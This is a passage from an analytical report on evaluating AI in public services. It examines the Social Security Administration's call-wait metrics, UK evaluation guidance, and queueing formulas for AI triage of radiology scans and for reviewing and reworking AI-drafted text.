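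| Callers who reached an employee | Number | Average wait | Average if callbacks count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on hold | 9.3 million | 59 minutes | 59 minutes |
| Took a callback | 23.8 million | 109 minutes | 0 minutes |
| All | 33.1 million | 95 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 17 minutes are close to the published 15.9, and the auditor found that the agency had calculated its figures accurately. Time on hold is worth reporting separately because a caller waiting for a callback can do other things. But according to Nextgov, the agency and its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, also called this figure the "wait time", although the average caller who reached an employee had waited more than an hour and a half.

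The average speed of answer can improve while service stays the same if callers who take a callback are counted as waiting zero minutes. Suppose ten callers each reach an employee after 60 minutes. The average is 30 minutes if five of them take a callback and six minutes if nine do.

Service improved during 2025. Between October 2024 and September 2025, the average time on hold fell from 51 minutes to 19, and the average wait for a callback fell from 109 minutes to 62. The sharpest drop came after the agency began moving about 1,000 employees a day from field offices to the phones in July 2025, when the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 within a month. The AI agent was probably not the main reason for that drop.

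All these averages leave out the calls that ended without help, about 25 million of 93.5 million. Some callers got a busy message and others gave up. The agency also cancels any callback it has not made by the end of the day, so some of the longest waits are not counted in the average. The agency could not give the auditor a median.

The choice of baseline also affects how large the improvement looks. The Social Security Administration (2026) reported an average speed of answer of 0.6 minutes for July 2026, down from 34 minutes in fiscal 2024. In October, *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gave the agency's figures as 5.6 minutes for the whole year, down from 28 in fiscal 2024. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Larson quotes Bisignano comparing "under 5 minutes" with 42, which matches the worst month of fiscal 2024. All these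 figures measure speed of answer, so they don't show how long people waited for callbacks in 2026.

#### Calls kept from staff and problems solved

Call centres use the word "deflection" for calls that automation keeps away from staff. A deflected caller may have got an answer or given up. In July 2025, Government Executive (2025) reported the agency's claim that automation or a callback now handled 90% of calls. That figure combines finished calls with promises to ring back. From May to September 2025, 3.8 million callers hung up on the automated system without completing anything.

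The agency measures whether callers' problems were solved, but only for some callers. In its survey after calls, 87% of respondents said the first contact had resolved their issue. Callers who dealt only with automation never get this survey, so the figure doesn't measure how well the AI agent resolves problems. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes a call by John McGing, a former SSA employee, about preventing overpayments to his son. The AI agent gave him stock answers to other questions until it malfunctioned and put him through to a person, though one call can't show how often this happens.

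A better measure would be the share of callers handled by the automated system who got what they called for and did not contact the agency about it again within, say, 30 days. The agency could check its records to see whether it sent a caller a replacement Medicare card. For questions like McGing's, it would have to survey a sample of callers, because people who give up do not call back either.

Moving staff to the phones also required balancing measures in the offices they left. Nextgov's *Social Security is directing employees who normally process benefits to answer phones* (2026) quotes one of these employees on the callers: "We are the workers who process the claims they are waiting for." The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026), a left-leaning think tank, argues that the push for faster answers hurt people who need help from local offices. The agency told the auditor that it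 had seen no major problems there, and it has since reported field office waits more than 30% shorter than in fiscal 2024 and a 23% smaller backlog of initial disability claims. The auditor did not examine the field offices. Even if the agency's figures are right, these services might have improved more if the staff had stayed.

### The UK guidance and the four-level framework

Two published frameworks help evaluators choose measures for AI in public services and development work. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in December 2024, recommends starting with a theory of change, a diagram of how the project's activities should lead to outputs, outcomes and long-term impacts. The diagram includes the assumptions behind each link and the harms that might follow. Evaluators then record a baseline before the system is introduced, consider a randomised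 trial before other designs, and check whether effects differ between groups. The guidance also suggests a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine that the project has failed and propose reasons. This is a good way to find balancing measures.

Queues and staffing get little attention in its four invented case studies.

| Case study | What the evaluators measure | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags suspicious grant applications | Rejections and successful appeals | Officers' time on extra checks, and applicants' waits |
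| A language model helps officials write briefing notes | Hours per note and quality | What officials do with the hours saved |
| A chatbot answers questions on a government website | User satisfaction and calls to the help centre | Whether people who stopped calling had solved their problem |
| A wearable device warns GPs that a lung patient is getting worse | Flare-ups and hospital admissions | GPs' time on the warnings, and other patients' waits |

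In the second case, officials with the model spend 3 hours 15 minutes on each note, and those without it spend 4 hours 55 minutes. Officials in both groups write about five notes each. Each official with the model therefore saves over eight hours, but the department gets no more notes, and the evaluators don't ask how the time was used. The evaluators still multiply the saving per note by the number of notes written per year to estimate the potential gain across the civil service, though they warn that it may not hold at scale.

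The first case contains a mistake about balancing measures. Officers using the software reject 10% of about 20,000 applications, and the others reject 5% of about the same number. The same share of rejected applicants win their appeals in both groups, and the evaluators conclude that the software did not lead to more rejections of legitimate applications. But the software group had twice as many rejections, so it also had twice as many successful appeals. If 4% of rejected applicants won their appeals, that would be 80 people with the software and 40 without it. The evaluators should have divided successful appeals by all applications, not by rejections.

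The second framework, from *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, has four levels and is meant for charities and their funders. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) turns the levels into steps and minimum requirements. Level 1 tests whether the AI system performs as intended, on at least 30 to 50 typical cases and with at least one safety measure. Level 2 examines whether people start using the product and keep using it. Level 3 covers changes in what users think, feel and do, with at least one early warning of harm. Level 4 compares outcomes such as learning, health or income between people who had the product and people who did not, and evaluators should "measure true outcomes, not proxies".

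This ladder suits a product that one person uses alone, such as a maths tutor on a phone. Its middle levels describe the user, and none of the four covers queues or staff. At level 2, a tenant who returns to a chatbot five times about the same leak would count as a retained user. One of Abrol and colleagues' examples does involve staff time, a trial of the essay-marking system Letrus in Brazilian schools. Teachers passed repetitive marking to the AI and used the saved time to give students more individual attention, and the students scored higher on national writing tests.

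Another example is an AI helpline for pregnant women. A caller describes a headache, vomiting and blurred vision, and the AI offers to connect her to a trained nurse at once. The answer scores 93%, but the evaluators do not measure how long she then waits for the nurse.

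## Estimating who waits less and who waits more under AI prioritisation

A manager who has chosen a waiting time as her outcome can estimate how AI prioritisation would change it before buying the system. She needs to know how many cases arrive per hour, how long each one takes, what share are urgent, and the model's sensitivity and false-positive rate. The estimate covers a single queue, so she also needs the workflow map to see how much that queue affects the whole pathway.

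### The formula for two priority classes

Suppose one radiologist reads scans in the order they arrive, and her hospital then installs a model that flags some of them. She now reads flagged scans first, but always finishes the scan she is reading, a rule queueing theorists call non-preemptive priority. Suppose also that scans arrive at random, and that flagged and unflagged scans take equally long to read on average.

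Her utilisation, u, is the share of time she is busy, and u1 is the part of u due to flagged scans. W0 is the mean reading time left on the scan in progress when a new one arrives, counting zero if she is idle. With exponential read times, a scan in progress needs another S on average, where S is the mean read time, so W0 = u × S.

Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, derives the two waits with the rule already used for the clerk's queue, Little's law (mean number waiting = arrival rate × mean wait). A flagged scan waits for the scan in progress and for the flagged scans already in the queue. By Little's law, reading those takes u1 × W1 on average, where W1 is the mean wait of a flagged scan. So W1 = W0 + u1 × W1, and therefore

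W1 = W0 / (1 − u1).

The wait of an unflagged scan, W2, has four parts:

- the scan in progress, W0
- the flagged scans already waiting, u1 × W1
- the unflagged scans already waiting, (u − u1) × W2
- the flagged scans that arrive later and overtake it, u1 × W2

The first two parts add up to W1 and the other two to u × W2. So W2 = W1 + u × W2, and therefore

W2 = W1 / (1 − u) = W0 / ((1 − u1)(1 − u)).

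An unflagged scan waits 1/(1 − u) times as long as a flagged one, whatever the model's accuracy. At 80% utilisation (u = 0.8), it waits five times as long. Without the model, every scan waits W0 / (1 − u) on average, by the same formula as for the clerk at the repairs desk. The method extends to more than two classes, and *Triage effectiveness* applies it to the five priority levels of an emergency department.

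### A worked example

Ten scans arrive per hour and each takes five minutes to read, so u is 83% and W0 is 4.2 minutes. If scans are read in order of arrival, the average wait is 25 minutes.

Of the ten scans in an average hour, one shows the disease. The model has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, so it flags an average of 0.9 scans with the disease and 0.9 without it each hour. Those 1.8 scans take the radiologist nine minutes to read, so u1 is 15%. Flagged scans then wait 4.2 / 0.85 = 4.9 minutes, and unflagged ones wait six times as long, 29.4 minutes. Weighting these two waits by the share of each group that is flagged or unflagged gives the average wait for patients with the disease and for those without it.

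| Patients | Share flagged | Mean wait without AI | Mean wait with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 90% | 25 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| Without the disease | 10% | 25 minutes | 27.0 minutes |

Patients with the disease wait 7.4 minutes on average, but their wait depends on whether the model detects it. The nine in ten whose disease it detects wait an average of 4.9 minutes. The one in ten whose disease it misses waits an average of 29.4 minutes, which is longer than without the model. At this hospital, the model misses a patient with the disease about once every ten hours. The wait of missed patients would be a good balancing measure, although the hospital can only calculate it once the radiologist has found the disease.

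The same arithmetic applies to the repairs desk. At nine messages an hour, the clerk would reach dangerous messages after about 11 minutes on average instead of 54.

### Where the saved minutes come from

In an average hour, the one patient with the disease saves 17.6 minutes, and the nine others lose about two minutes each, or 17.6 in total. While scans are waiting, the radiologist reduces the backlog of unread work by one minute for every minute she works, whichever scan she picks. So when all scans take equally long on average, reordering them can't change the total time patients spend waiting. Kleinrock's conservation law is the general version of this rule, and it weights each class's wait by its share of utilisation.

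Prioritisation is therefore worthwhile if a minute's delay harms the patients who move forward more than it harms those who move back. That is plausible when patients without the disease have healthy scans. But the patients who move back may include some with another urgent condition that the model is not designed to detect.

*A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* simulated AI prioritisation of brain scans that take 30 minutes each. The model detected blockages of a large artery on one type of scan. Bleeding beneath the skull, which is also urgent, shows up on another type, and the simulation had no model to detect it. Patients with blockages always saved more time on average than patients with bleeding lost, because many patients shared the delay. Lowering the model's threshold made it flag more scans. The time saved peaked at a false-positive rate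 of about 20%, when the average delay for patients with bleeding was under 15 minutes. At higher rates, the saving shrank and the delay grew to about 50 minutes.

The rule about total waiting does not hold if read times differ and the radiologist can tell in advance which scans will be quick, because reading those first cuts the average wait. *The M/G/1 priority system* calculates the effect of always taking the shortest job. At 80% utilisation and an average of five minutes per read, the mean wait would fall from 20 minutes to 9.4, but a scan that takes 25 minutes to read would wait 74 minutes. A model that predicted read times could therefore reduce the average wait, but a model that predicts disease can do so only if diseased scans happen to be quicker to read. If they are slower, moving them forward makes the average wait longer.

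### Load, accuracy and the threshold

The same model saves very different amounts of time at different loads.

| Scans per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait without AI | Mean wait with AI, patients with the disease | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 3.6 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 25 minutes | 7.4 minutes | 17.6 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 43.5 minutes |

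Improving the model makes much less difference than an increase in workload. At ten scans an hour, the saving is 17.6 minutes, and one more scan per hour adds 26 minutes to it. Raising sensitivity to 95% and cutting the false-positive rate to 5% would halve both kinds of error but add only about 1.5 minutes, and a perfect model would add 2.8.

That last comparison also shows why minutes saved are a poor measure of how well a department is doing. The saving is largest at 11 scans an hour, but patients with the disease wait longer at that rate than at ten, and about three times as long as they would at five scans an hour with no model. A manager comparing hospitals should therefore look at the waits as well as the savings.

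Flagging more scans does not necessarily help either. If the model flagged every scan, u1 would equal u, and the formula for flagged scans would again give 25 minutes. Flagging scans at random would not shorten the wait for patients with the disease on average, because they would be no more likely than anyone else to move forward. With a very cautious threshold that gave 99% sensitivity and a 50% false-positive rate, patients with the disease would wait 8.1 minutes on average, not much longer than before, but the 1% whom the model missed would wait 46 minutes.

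All this assumes that the model checks every scan in the queue. In the brain-scan simulation, it checked only the 30% of scans that could show a blockage. If it had flagged all of those, it would still have moved patients with blockages forward by putting one type of scan ahead of the other, which a hospital could do without buying a model.

The waits in the example also depend on how much read times vary. If every read took exactly five minutes, the average work remaining on the scan in progress would be half as long, and so would every wait. The manager should therefore time a few dozen reads and use them to calculate W0, which is half the arrival rate multiplied by the mean of the squared read times.

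### Interruptions, emergencies and a second radiologist

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 AI devices for prioritising medical images. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for the agency's researchers to estimate how much time such a device saves. The method covers reading rooms too complicated for the short formulas above.

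The method lists the possible states of the queue, such as one emergency, two flagged scans and three unflagged ones, and the rates at which the queue moves between them. The share of time spent in each state then gives the average waits. Because the list of states is infinite, Thompson and colleagues group those in which higher-priority cases occupy every radiologist, and approximate how long such periods last. Their calculations agreed closely with simulations, and *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* later found the model's predictions in line with the time saved at a real hospital.

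They assume that a radiologist stops reading an unflagged scan as soon as a flagged one arrives and later resumes where she left off. Under that rule, a flagged scan waits only for other flagged scans. In the worked example, its wait would fall from 4.9 minutes to 0.9, and the average wait for all patients with the disease would fall from 7.4 minutes to 3.8. Interrupting the radiologist would therefore help these patients more than making the model perfect.

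When read times are alike, the formulas imply that the saving with interruptions is 1/u times the saving without them. The brain-scan simulation produced the same ratio, which was 1.25 at 80% utilisation and approached 1 as the queue filled up. In a very busy room, a flagged scan usually has others ahead of it anyway.

But the calculation assumes that interruptions take no time. In the example, the radiologist would be interrupted about 1.2 times per hour. If she lost one minute each time finding her place again, her utilisation would rise by two percentage points, and the mean wait for all patients would increase from 25 minutes to roughly 29. A hospital that plans to interrupt its radiologists should measure this lost time first.

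Thompson and colleagues calculate that a device with about 95% sensitivity and 88% specificity saves 36 minutes per patient with the disease when one radiologist works at 80% utilisation, each read takes ten minutes, and 10% of patients have the disease. (They also write "about an hour", which cannot be right because the average wait without the device is only 40 minutes.) At 30% utilisation, the same formulas give a saving of just over three minutes.

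Changing the reading room had these effects:

| Change | Effect on the saving for patients with the disease |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists instead of one | Smaller |
| Half the cases are emergencies that override every flag | About the same |
| Longer reads for scans without the disease, at the same utilisation | Larger |

The saving is smaller with a second radiologist because waits are already shorter when two people share a queue, as with the two clerks at the repairs desk. Longer reads increase the saving because they lengthen the waits that a flagged scan skips.

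The journal version, *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (2024), concludes that these devices are most effective in busy, short-staffed reading rooms. This is correct if effectiveness means minutes saved, but it doesn't show that a device is the best remedy for a staff shortage.

They also convert the time saved into a health benefit, citing a study of stroke treatment in which 3.9% of patients had less disability for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment started. By that ratio, saving 36 minutes would benefit about 9% of patients. This holds only if the later steps preserve the whole time saving, which they did not in LungIMPACT.

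### Better predictions or more capacity

The formulas can also compare the effect of a better model with the effect of more reading time. Suppose a colleague takes over one of the ten scans per hour, chosen at random, and reads it promptly.

| Arrangement at ten scans an hour | Mean wait, patients with the disease | Mean wait, other patients |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, no AI | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
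| With the original model | 7.4 minutes | 27.0 minutes |
| With half as many errors of each kind | 5.9 minutes | 27.1 minutes |
| With the original model, a colleague reads one scan in ten | 5.6 minutes | 16.0 minutes |
| Two radiologists, no AI | 1.1 minutes | 1.1 minutes |

The fourth row gives the waits for the nine scans that stay in the queue. Five minutes of a colleague's time per hour shortens the wait for patients with the disease slightly more than halving the model's errors does, and it saves everyone else 11 minutes. The original model is still valuable, because without it the colleague would have to take nearly three scans an hour to bring the average wait down to 7.4 minutes. A second full-time radiologist would reduce waits more than any model, but would cost far more and be idle most of the time.

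*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) compares expanding public programmes with improving the predictions they use to decide whom to help, as in tutoring for pupils at risk of dropping out. It defines the prediction-access ratio as the gain from helping slightly more people divided by the gain from predicting slightly better. A ratio of 10 means that expanding the programme is the better investment unless it costs more than ten times as much as an equal step in prediction.

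In his simplest model, the benefit of help follows a bell curve across people. The ratio is γ/α, where γ is the correlation between predicted and actual benefit and α is the share of people the programme can reach. If the predictions explain 4% of the variation in benefit, γ is 0.2, and the ratio is 10 for a programme that reaches 2% of people. When help is scarce and mostly beneficial, treating two people usually does more good than working out which of them would benefit more.

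Perdomo limits this conclusion to programmes that benefit most recipients, whose planners know what each option costs, and whose predictions rest on a correct statistical model. The conclusion does not apply to an invasive medical test, for example, where a good prediction also protects people the test would harm.

In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) study programmes that try to find the people in greatest need, and call prediction "a first and last-mile effort". Better prediction helps a lot when selection is close to random, and again when prediction is nearly perfect and the programme has just enough places for everyone in need. Between those extremes, adding capacity usually helps more than an equal improvement in prediction, at least while the programme has no more places than there are people in need.

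One study used records of about 275,000 German jobseekers and a model that explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. An employment office that screened the tenth of jobseekers with the highest predicted risk would find 28% of the long-term unemployed, and one that screened the highest-risk quarter would find 56%. To find three quarters of them, it would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers. A decision tree simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper found only 1 to 8% fewer of the long-term unemployed than the full model.

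These results do not transfer directly to a queue. In the jobseeker study, capacity determines who gets help at all, and a false positive does no harm beyond using up a place. In a reading queue with utilisation below 100%, the radiologist eventually reads every scan, but a false positive delays other patients. The worked example shows a similar first-mile effect, since the original model saves 17.6 minutes and perfecting it saves only 2.8 more. That effect follows from the queueing formulas, not from Perdomo's theorems.

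Even within such programmes, the answer depends on the planner's goal. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) simulated cash payments to poor households in Ethiopia, using survey data on 4,694 households. The planner could pay for more household surveys, at $13 each, or for more payments of $100. If the goal was to reach more poor households, expanding the programme had the larger effect per step but cost about eight times as much, and a typical programme already balanced the two about right. If the goal gave more weight to money that reached the very poorest, the planner did better to spend much of the initial budget on surveys.

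The radiology manager faces a similar choice. If she counts only the waits of patients with the disease, halving the model's errors and sending one scan in ten to a colleague help almost equally, and she can choose the cheaper. If she counts everyone's waits equally, a more accurate model will not shorten the total when read times are alike; only added capacity or faster reading will.

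## Counting human review and rework

AI prioritisation changes only the order in which people handle cases, whereas generative AI, which writes text or code, changes the work on each case. Suppose the housing association buys a model that drafts replies to tenants. The clerk no longer writes the replies, but she has to check them. If she overlooks a wrong appointment date, the electrician makes a wasted trip and somebody has to book another. The human attention that the reply takes includes the checking, the wasted trip and the rebooking.

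Bartolucci and Vivo express this as a formula. Write r for the time a person spends reviewing a draft, p for the probability that an error escapes the review, and R for the mean time it takes to repair an escaped error. The mean human attention per AI-assisted task is then

r + p × R.

In the main example, a task takes one hour by hand. With AI, review takes 30 minutes, and 15% of tasks still contain an error afterward. Repairing an error takes about 140 minutes, so the average task takes 30 + 0.15 × 140 = 51 minutes, 15% less than by hand.

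A longer review lets fewer errors through. The model assumes that

p = p∞ + (p0 − p∞) × e^(−κr),

where p0 is the error rate of unchecked drafts, p∞ is the rate that remains however long the review takes, and κ is the reviewer's skill at finding errors. The first minutes of review therefore catch the most. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, gives one measured pair of rates: the review reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

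### Why a few long tasks lengthen the queue

Nearly every task in the example takes about an hour by hand. With AI, 85% of tasks take 30 minutes and the rest average almost three hours. The squared coefficient of variation, c², measures the spread in task times as the variance divided by the square of the mean. It is 0.10 by hand and 1.25 with AI.

The spread matters because a new task is more likely to arrive during a long task than a short one. If a worker alternates between tasks of 10 and 110 minutes, the average is 60 minutes, but she spends eleven twelfths of her working time on the long ones. A task that arrives while she is busy waits an average of 51 minutes for her to finish the current one, compared with 30 minutes if every task took 60.

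For tasks that arrive at random, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s, gives the mean wait W from the mean service time S, utilisation u and c²:

W = S × u / (1 − u) × (1 + c²) / 2.

With exponential service times, c² is 1 and this becomes the formula for the clerk's queue. The table applies it to a team that can supply one hour of attention per hour. The last two columns add the time people spend on the task itself.

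| Tasks per hour | Mean wait by hand | Mean wait with AI | Wait plus work by hand | Wait plus work with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 hours | 0.33 hours | 1.24 hours | 1.18 hours |
| 0.5 | 0.55 hours | 0.71 hours | 1.55 hours | 1.56 hours |
| 0.76 | 1.74 hours | 1.75 hours | 2.74 hours | 2.60 hours |
| 0.9 | 4.95 hours | 3.11 hours | 5.95 hours | 3.96 hours |

At 0.5 tasks an hour, AI makes the average task 15% shorter and the average wait 29% longer. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the variance wedge. The waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour, and above that rate AI shortens them, because a nearly full queue benefits so much from any cut in the average workload. In general, AI shortens the wait only if

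(1 + c² with AI) / (1 + c² by hand) < (S by hand / S with AI)² × (1 − u with AI) / (1 − u by hand).

The left side is 2.05 in this example. The right side is 1.59 at 0.5 tasks an hour and 3.25 at 0.9.

The wedge looks less serious in the last two columns. When the time spent on the work itself is included, AI is at most about a minute slower on average at any load. At 0.5 tasks an hour, the 85% of tasks without an escaped error take 1.21 hours on average, compared with 1.55 hours by hand, while the other 15% take about three and a half hours. The example gives more reason to track the slowest cases than to expect slower service overall.

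### Rescuing an overloaded team

A team that can't keep up with its tasks by hand can keep up with AI only if r + p × R is less than the time a task takes by hand and the team uses AI for enough tasks.

Suppose 1.1 tasks arrive per hour. The team is then short of 0.1 hours of attention every hour, and each task that moves to AI saves 0.15 hours. It has to move 0.67 tasks an hour, or about 61% of them. As a formula, with λ for the arrival rate and C for the hours of attention available per hour, the smallest sufficient share is

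(λ × S by hand − C) / (λ × (S by hand − S with AI)).

When 61% of tasks go through AI, the team has no slack. The mean wait would settle at about 52 hours if 70% of tasks went through AI, and at about 14 hours if all of them did. If more than 1.18 tasks arrived an hour, the team could not keep up even if every task went through AI.

The result also depends heavily on rework. At 1.1 tasks an hour, the rescue becomes impossible once the escape rate rises from 15% to 17.5%. A manager who recorded the 30 minutes of review but not the rework would conclude that moving 18% of tasks was enough, and the backlog would keep growing. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that this mistake is easy to make when customers, auditors or another team have to deal with the escaped errors.

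### Why a busy reviewer checks less

So far we have assumed that every draft receives the same review. In practice, a reviewer can glance at a draft and judge how risky it looks. We write π for her estimate of the probability that it contains an error, K for the loss if the error gets past review, and θ for the loss from each hour she spends, which comes from delaying everyone else in the queue.

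The first moments of review reduce the expected loss at a rate of κ × K × π per hour. Checking is worthwhile only if this exceeds θ, so she should check a draft only if π is above the threshold

π* = θ / (κ × K).

Above the threshold, the best review time is ln(π/π*)/κ, which reduces the remaining risk to π*. When the queue grows, θ rises, which raises the threshold, so she passes more drafts unread and stops sooner on the rest.

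In one simulation, Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common while tasks kept arriving at the same rate. The extra review and rework lengthened the queue, and the threshold rose from 11% to 33%. Reviewers therefore spent less time on each risky draft. A draft with a 50% chance of an error would have received 46 minutes of review before the change and 13 minutes after.

This conclusion depends on K staying fixed while the queue grows. If an escaped error comes back to the same team, repairing it also takes time that has become more valuable. If the whole loss were the team's own rework, so that K = θ × R, then θ would cancel out, the threshold would be 1/(κ × R), and congestion would give no reason to check less. The conclusion holds when the loss falls mainly on customers or other teams, or when the repair can wait for a quieter day. A manager could reduce the problem by charging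 rework to the team that let the error through.

Checking can also decline without anyone choosing to check less. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models a fixed amount of human checking capacity alongside automated checks. If automated checks cover 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, 60% gets done. If AI then doubles the volume of work, the share falls to 40%. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) similarly argues that once the claims in submitted scientific papers need more checking than reviewers can do, the probability that anyone checks a given claim falls in proportion.

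The trade-off between care and delay is older than generative AI. In *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013) analysed when a diagnostician should run another test while other people are waiting. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* reports laboratory tests of such rules. People's decisions in these tests showed biases, so real reviewers may not follow the threshold formula closely.

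Reviewers do let errors through. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), as summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, primary care physicians received AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. They submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. The experiment doesn't show that workload was the cause.

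### How much depends on the assumptions

The example uses illustrative numbers and treats review and rework as one uninterrupted block of work. In practice, people often find errors days later. The same formula can estimate the effect of these delayed repairs if they arrive at effectively random times. The table shows the effects of delayed repairs and of uneven arrivals at 0.5 tasks an hour.

| Assumption | Mean wait by hand | Mean wait with AI |
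|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.55 hours | 0.71 hours |
| Repairs arrive later and join the back of the queue | 0.55 hours | 0.55 hours |
| Repairs arrive later and go to the front | 0.55 hours | 0.67 hours for new tasks |
| Tasks arrive in bursts | 1.55 hours | 1.34 hours |

In the second row, the wedge nearly disappears for new tasks because no task has to wait behind a review and its repair together, but tasks with escaped errors have to queue twice. The third row is closer to what happens when repairs are urgent.

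The last row uses Kingman's approximation, which replaces the 1 in the formula's 1 + c² with the c² for the gaps between arrivals, here set to 3. Bartolucci and Vivo expect bursts to make the wedge worse, but their own formula implies the opposite when AI reduces the average task time, because bursts add more waiting to the route with the longer tasks. The approximation is most accurate for busy queues, so the exact figures at this load are uncertain.

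Treating the team as a single pool is a more serious simplification. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, of which junior staff do 48 and a senior colleague does 12. If only the senior colleague can check the AI's drafts and repair its errors, her work per task rises from 12 minutes to 51, even though the total falls from 60 to 51. The juniors have free time, but they can't use it to shorten her queue. The manager should therefore do the calculation for the people who can approve the work, not for the whole department.

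Treating all tasks as alike also means that, in the model, the shortest wait always comes from sending either every task through AI or none, unless the manual queue is overloaded. A manager who can tell which tasks suit the AI would do better to split them. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* (Doss, Aryee and colleagues, 2026) reports critical errors in six of 68 AI-drafted clinic notes, typically after visits with little speech or a lot of background noise. The surgeon could write the notes for such visits himself and use AI for the others.

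### Measurements outside software

The most complete measurements of both review and rework come from radiology. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists wrote from AI drafts with 11,980 they had written before using the drafts. The mean time per report fell from 189 seconds to 160. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones.

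The 15.5% time saving is almost the same as in Bartolucci and Vivo's example, but the correction rate is about a hundredth of their 15%. Huang and colleagues put the total saving at more than 63 hours, which is longer than one extra correction could have taken. Colleagues who reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which were AI-assisted also found no difference in accuracy. But the study was not randomised, and it counted corrections without timing them. It would also have missed errors that nobody noticed or that doctors settled by phone.

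Two smaller studies report the spread as well as the mean. Doss and colleagues timed one hand surgeon writing notes and editing drafts from an older version of ChatGPT. In *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Arens, Ngo and colleagues (2025) timed doctors correcting AI summaries of eye patients' records. They used each doctor's typing speed to estimate how long it would take to write the summaries without AI.

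| | Hand surgery notes | Eye clinic summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time by hand | 81 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Mean time to correct the draft | 55 seconds | 54 seconds |
| c² by hand | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| c² with AI | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| Mean squared time with AI, compared with by hand | 56% | 47% |

In both studies, AI made times more variable relative to their mean, as the model assumes. But it reduced the mean time so much that the mean squared time also fell. If AI lowers both, the formula implies shorter waits at every load.

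These figures leave out rework after the doctor has approved the text, and even a little could change the result. Suppose one hand surgery note in 100 was sent back and took ten minutes to correct. The average time per note would rise only from 55 to 61 seconds, but the mean squared time would more than double and exceed that of notes written by hand. Below about 42% utilisation, AI would then lengthen the wait, although only by seconds. A study of 68 notes would have an even chance of including no such case.

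Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, analysed 90 million words from one translation agency. Translators who edited machine output worked 66% faster on average than those who translated from scratch, but results ranged from 130% faster (English to French) to 7% slower (English to Swedish). Hours per 1,000 words varied 31% more with machine output when she included extreme values, and 35% less when she removed them. Some extremes were logging errors and others may have been real, so we can't tell from these records whether AI made the slow jobs slower.

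A second linguist revised every translation and also worked 38% faster when the first had edited machine output. So the first linguist didn't save time simply by passing extra work to the second. Terribile suggests that the texts may have been easier, the first drafts may have been better, or the revisers may have been less careful. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a later check of the finished translations.

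AI drafts save clinicians time writing replies to patients' messages, but reading the drafts takes up much of that time. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* compared clinicians who started from a blank reply with those who kept at least a tenth of the AI's draft. The second group spent less time writing (a median of 74 seconds instead of 88) but more time before they started (53 seconds instead of 34), and total time did not differ significantly. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* found a similar pattern in one group of physicians, whose median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31 after the drafts were introduced, while reply time fell from 70 to 65. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes the measured time savings across such studies as inconsistent, although many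 clinicians felt that their burden had fallen.

Drafts that nobody uses also take time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of drafts. The AI drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no reply. An average over only the replies that staff sent would leave out any time they spent on drafts for the other messages.

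*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 studies, found that few reported editing work in a comparable way, and judged none to be at low risk of bias. The evidence shows that review can take less time than writing, but these limits make it too thin to establish how often rework cancels the time saved.

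### What to log

An organisation can measure most of the inputs from its own records if every correction carries the number of the original task.

| Input | What to record | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate | When each task arrives | Daily averages hide busy hours |
| Time by hand | Working time per task before AI, including later corrections | Work done by hand also contains errors |
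| Review time | Time spent on every draft, including rejected ones | Software may not count time spent looking things up |
| Escape rate | Approved tasks that come back because of an error | Recent errors may not have come to light yet |
| Rework time | Time that everyone spends on the correction | Other teams may keep separate records |
| Capacity | Hours that qualified reviewers have available | Job titles do not show who can approve work |

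The manager can calculate the means and c² from the individual times. She should follow both groups for the same period, for example 90 days after approval, because AI-assisted tasks from last week will otherwise seem to need less rework than manual ones from last year. To estimate how well reviewers find errors, she can have a second person recheck a random sample of approved drafts, including some that the first reviewer passed without reading. Comparing results from quiet and busy weeks would also show whether checking gets worse when reviewers are busy.

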